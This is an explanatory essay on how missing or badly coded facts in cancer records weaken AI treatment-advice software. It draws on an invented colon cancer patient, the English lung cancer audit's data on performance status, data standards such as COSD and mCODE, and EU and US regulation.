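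Even when a summary has no leakage, a match can mean little. Suppose the invented patient's summary contains only "metastatic colon cancer, stable disease after four months of chemotherapy" and the model recommends capecitabine tablets as a lighter maintenance treatment. Her oncologist recommended the same, so a concordance study would count this as a success. But the model would have chosen the tablets for the wrong reason, and neither recommendation would do anything about the deposit in her liver.

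## Recovering the missing facts and recording new ones

Two facts would have made that match meaningful: that the invented patient's liver deposit is growing, and that nobody at home can disconnect a pump. The liver measurements are in the radiologist's reports, so software that receives the reports can recover them. Only the patient and her oncologist know that nobody at home can disconnect a pump, so somebody has to ask one of them and record the answer.

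| Remedy | What it can recover or add | What it will miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that reads notes and reports | Facts in text that never reached a field | Anything nobody wrote | Access to the documents, and checking |
| Questionnaire before the visit | Facts nobody had asked the patient about | The clinician's reasons | Somebody has to read the answers |
| AI note-taker | Facts that people say aloud but do not write | Facts nobody mentions | Consent, and storing recordings |
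| Required field on a form | A fact that clinicians know but tend to leave out | Anything the form does not ask | Time for every patient |
| Form that an LLM fills in first | The same facts, with less typing | Anything absent from the notes | Checking every field |
| One question at the moment of decision | The reason for a choice | Choices that trigger no question | Interruptions |

An outdated entry needs a simpler remedy, which is a date beside the fact and a rule for when to ask again.

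### What the data standards have room for

Hospitals in England send coded data to the national cancer registry using a standard called the Cancer Outcomes and Services Dataset (COSD), which lists the facts to report and the possible answers. *Core – Cancer Care Plan*, a page of its 2026 user guide, lists the contents of a care plan: the date of the treatment decision, the aim of treatment, the types of treatment planned and, if no active treatment is planned, one main reason.

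If the invented patient lived in England, her care plan might contain "non curative" and "chemotherapy". When her oncologist moved her from the pump to tablets, neither entry would change, because the tablets are chemotherapy too. The guide also allows only one care plan per record, even if the treatment later changes. A separate national dataset on drug treatment would show the new drug, but the care plan has nowhere to record the reason for the change, because its reason field applies only to patients having no treatment.

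The codes for that field include "patient declined treatment", three kinds of unfitness (poor performance status, other illness and advanced cancer) and "other". The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's standard, *Reason(s) treatment not administered code N* (2014), has a similar list that also includes advanced age. Neither list has a code for a practical obstacle. A woman who turned down chemotherapy because she had no way of getting to the hospital would probably be recorded as having declined it, which would make a transport problem look like a preference.

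American developers also have mCODE, a standard for exchanging core cancer data through FHIR. It has fields for performance status, for whether the cancer is better, worse or stable, and for why a treatment ended. That covers more than the English care plan, but the reason a treatment ended is different from the reason the doctor preferred one option to another.

Standards committees have good reason to keep their lists short, because every field takes time at every hospital. A code list covering all the reasons for choosing between two drugs would be very long, and few doctors would search it. But committees needed codes mainly because computers could not interpret sentences. LLMs can, so a standard could now include a one-line free-text field, "main alternative and why not", and software could sort the entries.

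### How lung cancer teams came to record performance status

The best evidence that teams can learn to record a neglected fact comes from the National Lung Cancer Audit, which has reviewed lung cancer care in England every year since 2005. Lamé and colleagues note that just over 50% of patients had a recorded performance status when the audit began. The proportion was 86% in the audit's 2025 report, and its *State of the Nation 2026* (2026) gives 89.0% for the 39,409 people diagnosed in 2024, against a target of 90%.

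Most of the improvement in completeness came early. The NHS Information Centre's *National Lung Cancer Audit Report 2011* (2011) lists the 2010 figures by hospital trust, the organisation that runs one or more English hospitals. They average about 84% across 26 regional networks with 27,227 patients. Completeness therefore rose by roughly 30 percentage points in the five years to 2010, and by about five points in the next 14 years.

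Performance status was not a mandatory field, but the audit set a target for recording it, at first 85%, and published every trust's result. Hospitals also had their own reason to record it. The audit compared hospitals' treatment rates, and a hospital with a low rate might argue that its patients were frailer than most. The audit could take that into account only if the hospital had recorded their performance status. The 2011 report criticised hospitals that had not: "It is not good enough to blame such results on poor quality data".

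Completeness in the 2010 figures also depended heavily on local arrangements. In one network, the four trusts had completeness of 100%, 99.4%, 6.5% and 0%. Differences between patients at neighbouring hospitals are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The trust with no scores had recorded the cancer's stage for 89.0% of the same 219 patients, but it had no treatment data either. This makes a fault in the form or the data transfer a more likely explanation than staff failing to consider whether patients could walk.

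A target alone does not seem to be enough, and paying for staff time seems to matter too. The National Lung Cancer Audit's *NLCA annual report 2015* (2015) recommended that every tumour board appoint a clinical data lead with protected time, and that hospitals give a reason for every patient who had no cancer treatment.

Recording can also get worse. The audit originally had its own database and later switched to routine national data, and data quality suffered during the change. In 2010, the same 26 networks recorded whether the patient saw a specialist nurse in about 82% of cases. For 2024, the figure for England was 64.2%, and no trust reached the 90% target. The two figures come from different systems, so the fall may partly reflect the change in how data reach the audit. In autumn 2025, the audit began a project to improve its data on specialist nurse contact.

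Smoking status has the same 90% target but was only 45.7% complete in 2024. Performance status may have been more complete because oncologists use it to decide on treatment, while a patient's smoking history seldom changes the plan. Help at home does change the plan for patients on a pump, so its recording may also improve. A hospital could copy the audit on a small scale by publishing the share of patients on home pumps whose record gives the name of the person who will disconnect the pump.

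### Whether compulsory fields fill up with careless answers

One objection to mandatory fields is that people will enter anything to fill them. Lamé and colleagues, who favour structured fields for performance status, warn that making them mandatory can take more time and frustrate clinicians. At the 2022 workshop covered by the National Academies, Lawrence Shulman complained that hospitals keep adding items to the record and rarely remove any.

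If a compulsory field takes ten seconds to fill in, an oncologist who sees 20 patients a day will spend 100 minutes a day on 30 fields per patient. Under that load, the oncologist will start to choose whichever answer is quickest.

The English lung cancer data give some reassurance that teams have not widely filled in performance status just to get past the field. If they habitually entered 0, it would be the most common score, but the most common is 1, at 29.9% of all patients, compared with 21.9% for 0. The scores also track treatment closely, which random entries would not. Among people with early-stage lung cancer, 75.3% of those scored 0 had surgery, compared with 52.2% of those scored 1 and 19.2% of those scored 2.

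But a performance status score that tracks treatment could still be wrong, because a doctor who has already decided against surgery may choose a score that fits the decision. The audit also gives hospitals an incentive to record worse scores, because its target is for at least 70% of people with advanced disease and a score of 0 or 1 to receive drug treatment. Suppose a hospital has 100 such patients and treats 63, the national average. If the team scored ten of the untreated patients as 2 instead of 1, those patients would no longer count and the rate would rise to 63 out of 90, or 70%. Nothing suggests that hospitals do this, although the 2026 report advises them to check at tumour board meetings that performance status is accurate.

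A completeness target cannot detect such errors, since a wrong score counts as complete. Measuring accuracy would require a second clinician to score a sample of patients without knowing their treatment. Even a sample of 50 patients per hospital would reveal a serious problem.

The choice of answers matters as much as whether a field is compulsory. If the only options are "lives alone" and "does not live alone", a clerk who has not asked must either guess or leave the form unfinished. The physical activity field in the *COSD user guide v10.2.12* is a better model, with one code for patients who declined to answer and another for information that nobody recorded. A third code, for patients not yet asked, would help staff follow up.

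The 2010 audit shows why blanks need their own category. Of the patients who had seen a specialist nurse, 64.4% had cancer treatment, compared with 29.8% of those who had not and 44.8% of those with nothing recorded. If the patients with blanks were a mixture of the other two groups, with the same treatment rates, about 43% of them had seen a nurse, and counting every blank as "no" would have misclassified them.

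### Questions for the patient

A questionnaire before the visit can collect facts that software cannot supply because only the patient has them. Patients in England can complete the holistic needs assessment on paper or electronically, at home, in the clinic or by telephone, according to Macmillan's *HNA and care planning in England data summary*. The cancer charity suggests offering it around diagnosis, after treatment ends and whenever a patient's needs change. Repeating it when needs change is important for the invented patient, whose help at home might differ between month one and month four. The national dataset still leaves out the answers, but its codes, described in *Reporting meaningful personalised care data* (*British Journal of Nursing*, 2022), distinguish an assessment that the patient declined from one that nobody offered.

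A general question such as "Do you have any practical concerns?" may not help, because a patient who has never seen a chemotherapy pump does not know that living alone is a concern. A better question describes the task: "Somebody has to disconnect the pump at home after two days. Who could do this?" The hospital needs to ask this only when a pump is an option, and the answer can go straight to the nurse who would arrange a visit.

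Sending questions through an online patient portal is cheap, but it may miss the patients with the most to report. Chanita Hughes-Halbert, who spoke at the same workshop, and colleagues had found that social deprivation was associated with whether men with prostate cancer activated their portals. Gwen Darien pointed out that some patients have no computer, smartphone or broadband. If the hospital treats an unanswered questionnaire as "no problems", its records will be least accurate for the people it most needs to know about. A nurse would have to telephone the patients who do not reply.

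Staff also have to read the replies. Haematologists and oncologists at Shulman's hospital each received more than 160 portal messages a month on average. Another study presented at the workshop counted 1.9 messages to the oncologist and 3.5 to the oncology nurse for each outpatient appointment. Adding 15 questionnaire answers per patient to those messages will do little good, but a questionnaire that sends the pump nurse a single alert might help.

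Patients should be able to keep some answers out of the general record. Hughes-Halbert noted that clinicians' descriptions of social isolation can be stigmatising or offensive to a patient who reads them. In the pump example, the record needs only "nobody available to disconnect", and the patient does not have to explain that she and her daughter no longer speak. Darien recommended that clinician and patient check the entry together on the screen during the visit to build trust.

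### Recording what people say

An AI note-taker drafts the note from the conversation, and the clinician edits and signs it. It can help record facts that people say but do not write down, such as the oncologist's remark that tablets would be easier for somebody on her own, but it cannot capture facts that nobody mentions.

A social fact can be lost at several stages before it reaches the record, and the losses multiply. Suppose, as an invented example, that help at home comes up in 50% of the consultations where it matters, the software transcribes 95% of those remarks correctly, the drafting model keeps 60% of the correct transcriptions, and the clinician leaves 90% of those in the signed note. The record then contains the fact for 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 26%, of the consultations where it matters. Perfect transcription would raise this only to 27%, whereas asking every patient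 would raise it to 51%.

The drafting stage deserves the most suspicion, because a model that summarises 20 minutes of talk into one page has to leave things out, and a remark about a neighbour's car can sound like small talk. The omission is hard to notice because the finished note reads well and the clinician has no list of what is missing. These products are usually sold on the time they save, which does not measure what they omit. Johnetta Blakely's impression that her notes now contain more detail is encouraging, but a hospital could check by having two people read the transcripts of 100 consultations, mark every statement about home, travel, money, fear or the reason for a choice, and count how many appear in the signed notes. Results for each topic would be more useful than an overall score, since the model might keep nearly every drug dose and very few worries.

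If the software does drop such remarks, the simplest fix may be to instruct the drafting model to include a line on practical obstacles and a line on why the doctor chose this treatment, and to write "not discussed" for either one that didn't come up. The clinician would then see the gap while the patient was still in the room.

An automated note-taker at a tumour board could preserve the rejected options, which are otherwise lost. It would also record the irritation and disagreements that observers have heard at such meetings. Some specialists would speak less freely, and if they withheld their doubts, that would do more harm than poor minutes. A board could limit the damage by keeping only a short summary, approved by the chair, of the question, the recommendation, the main alternative and why the board rejected it. The hospital could then delete the audio.

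Consent is simpler in the clinic than at the tumour board, because the patient is there and can refuse. She should know who will hear the recording, how long the hospital will keep it and whether the supplier can use it to train its products. She also needs a way to pause the recording during the visit, since a woman who wants to talk about her husband's violence may otherwise not mention it. Relatives in the room need to agree too. Patients do not attend most tumour boards, so their hospital would have to ask them beforehand.

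### Forms that software fills in

Forms can change what boards write down. At Ohio State, the colorectal team with a template documented nearly all its cases. Forms also add typing, but an LLM that fills them in from the notes removes much of it. ONCOTIMIA, the Spanish system for lung cancer boards, took about 20 seconds per form with most models. Lorenzo and colleagues, who work for the company that makes it, did not measure how much staff time it saves.

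Checking the answers could use up much of the saving. At the best model's accuracy of 80%, a form with the paper's 15 core fields would have about three wrong answers, and staff would not know which three. But each answer links to the passages the model used, so a person can check it without searching the whole chart.

The test could not show how the system deals with missing facts, because Lorenzo and colleagues had another LLM check the ten synthetic histories for missing information and other faults, and corrected what it found. Real notes are not corrected in this way. Some of the form's fields, including treatment refusal, accept only yes or no, so "no" may be a guess if the notes do not mention refusal.

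The most useful idea in the system is that one answer can open further questions. Recording that a patient has refused treatment opens a block for details, and recording a recurrence opens one for where the cancer came back. A form for colon cancer could work the same way. Answering "yes" to "change of regimen" would open a line for the reason, and answering "yes" to "pump at home" would open one for the person who will disconnect it. Patients to whom neither applies would add no work.

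An LLM should fill in only the recorded facts on such a form. If it also drafted the reasons, a busy oncologist might accept "stable disease" as the reason for the invented patient. Leaving the reason blank for a person to complete takes longer but gives a better record.

### Asking for one reason

Software could instead generate a recommendation for each plausible value of a missing fact, and prompt the oncologist for that fact only if the recommendations differ. For the invented patient, the recommendation would switch between pump and tablets depending on help at home, so the oncologist would see one question before signing the order. If four of an oncologist's 20 daily patients trigger a question and each question takes 15 seconds to answer, the total is one minute a day, compared with the 100 minutes for 30 compulsory fields.

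This works only if the model detects that the fact is missing, and the withheld-field test would show whether it does. Somebody also has to decide which facts to try, because software that has never had a field for help at home will not try different values for it.

The other natural time to ask for a reason is when a doctor rejects the software's advice. A one-line question, "What made the other option better?", would capture the reason while the doctor still remembers it. A few suggested answers would speed this up, such as a practical obstacle, the patient's wish, frailty, an error in the data or disagreement with the evidence. The answer at the top of the list should vary, because one that always appears first will become the most common for no medical reason.

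If the software asks only after a rejection, however, it will collect reasons only for disagreements. If it had recommended capecitabine for the invented patient, her oncologist would have accepted, and the software would never have asked about the pump. A model trained on these reasons would have no data on why doctors agree with the software. Asking the same question in a random one in ten of the accepted cases would correct this with little extra work, since the analyst could count each of those answers ten times.

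Doctors may also answer defensively if they think their managers will use the reasons to judge them. English lung cancer teams have faced a similar problem, because the audit asks hospitals with low treatment rates to check the case notes to find out why each patient went untreated. That use is reasonable, but a hospital that wants frank answers about the pump should tell its doctors in advance who will read them.

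### What the rules ask for while gaps remain

Under the European Union's AI Act, the data used to develop a high-risk system should be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and "complete in view of the intended purpose". Developers also have to identify gaps in their data and consider how to address them. A hospital that controls the data entered into such a system must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

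Much decision support in oncology will be high-risk under the Act because it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The Act originally set August 2027 as the date for those products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028. Hospitals and developers should check the Act's current text before planning around either date.

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates treatment-advice software as a device depends partly on whether a clinician can independently review the basis of the advice. The FDA's 2022 guidance suggested that such software should flag missing, corrupted or unexpected input data. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, and developers should now use that version. For the invented patient, software could follow the 2022 suggestion by flagging a missing blood result and still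 omit any mention of her home, because it was not designed to take that information as input.

Since January 2025, a separate American rule has required makers of certified health record software to let users see certain facts about the predictive tools they supply, including whether a tool uses social data as an input and which patients the developers left out of training. The invented patient's oncologist could learn from this that a tool takes no account of social circumstances in general. The health department proposed in December 2025 to drop these requirements, so a hospital that wants the information would be wise to require it in its contracts.

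A more specific proposal, *Collaborative framework on responsible AI in LLM-driven CDSS for precision oncology* (Mathes, Ferber and colleagues, 2025), sets out ten principles for decision support software that uses patient data. Cancer Core Europe, a consortium of seven cancer centres, supported the work. Ten experts drafted the principles in 2024, and seven more from the consortium reviewed them. The paper illustrates the principles with a thought experiment about a woman with a rare cancer of the womb, so they have not yet been shown to work in a clinic.

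The first principle concerns data provenance, meaning where data came from, who produced it and what happened to it on the way. Developers should report the sources and collection dates of their data, whom they included and excluded, and statistics on what is missing. The hospital should also log the data that went into each use of the software, including the prompt, and any processing beforehand. Someone could then find out later that the model had received the invented patient's clinic note but not her radiology reports.

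However, statistics on missing data count only the blanks in fields that exist. If a dataset has no field for help at home, its report will show nothing missing on that subject, and the dataset will look more complete than one with that field filled in for 60% of patients. A developer could deal with this by adding to the report a short list of facts that clinicians consider when they choose a treatment but that the dataset has no fields for.

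Mathes and colleagues also recommend storing only data that are strictly necessary for the purpose, in line with European privacy law. This conflicts less than it seems to with the advice to record more, because the purpose determines both what to record and what to leave out. Clinicians deciding about the pump need to know who can disconnect it, but they do not need a recording of everything the patient said about her family.

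### Complete enough for one decision

The percentage of fields filled in is a poor guide to whether a record can support a decision. Suppose a form with 20 fields is used to help choose between a pump and tablets. One patient's form is 95% complete but cannot settle the choice, because the missing field is the name of somebody who can disconnect the pump. Another patient's form is 40% complete but probably can, because its eight filled fields include help at home, kidney function and the patient's own wishes.

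A better definition starts from the decision. Let r be the recorded facts, m a possible set of values for the missing ones, and a(r, m) the best option given both. The record is complete enough for that decision if

a(r, m) is the same for every plausible m.

Clinicians have to judge which facts belong in m and which values are plausible. The strict version will sometimes be too demanding, since a guess is good enough where a mistake would do little harm.

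The same reasoning applies to statistics about many patients. In the English audit, 93.1% of the people with data on nurse contact had seen a specialist nurse, above the 90% target. But the field was blank for 35.8% of patients. The true figure would be about 60% if none of those had seen a nurse and about 96% if all of them had, so the data are too incomplete to show whether England met the target. Performance status is much more complete, with 11.0% missing. In its risk-adjusted results, the audit handles such gaps by multiple imputation, which fills each blank several times with values that are likely for similar patients and then combines the results (*State of the Nation Report: Methodology Supplement*, 2026). This can work well for comparing hospitals, provided the recorded facts account for the pattern of gaps, but it cannot establish a fact about one patient, such as whether she can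 climb the stairs.

In 2011 the NHS Information Centre told hospitals to report a cancer patient's other illnesses only if they influenced treatment decisions. This reduces the work of recording, but a reader cannot tell whether an unlisted illness was absent or the doctor thought it irrelevant. An illness that did not matter for surgery may also matter for the next drug.

For the invented patient, the answer depends on which decision her oncologist is making:

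| Decision | Facts that could change it | Where they are now |
|---|---|---|
| Pump or tablets | Who can disconnect the pump, whether a nurse could visit, kidney function, her own preference | Kidney function is in her blood results; the rest is in nobody's file |
| Whether to stay on the same kind of drug | Growth in either organ during treatment | In the radiologist's reports, but not in the clinic note |
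| Whether to treat the liver deposit directly | Its size and position, any other deposits, her current fitness | Scans and reports cover the tumour; the ECOG score dates from before four months of chemotherapy |

Her record is therefore complete enough to show that the current treatment is failing in the liver, as long as the software receives the radiology reports. Before considering an operation, a doctor would have to reassess her fitness, which takes a few minutes at the next visit. Reading the record is not enough to choose between the pump and tablets, so somebody has to talk to her.

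Her oncologist could have written a better note in perhaps half a minute: "Liver 30 to 42 mm, lung 40 to 24 mm in four months. Pump stopped because nobody at home can disconnect it; visiting nurse not yet asked about. Liver deposit to tumour board." This note gives the change in each organ and the reason for the tablets. It also records that nobody has yet asked whether a visiting nurse could disconnect the pump, which a nurse could find out by telephoning the community nursing team.
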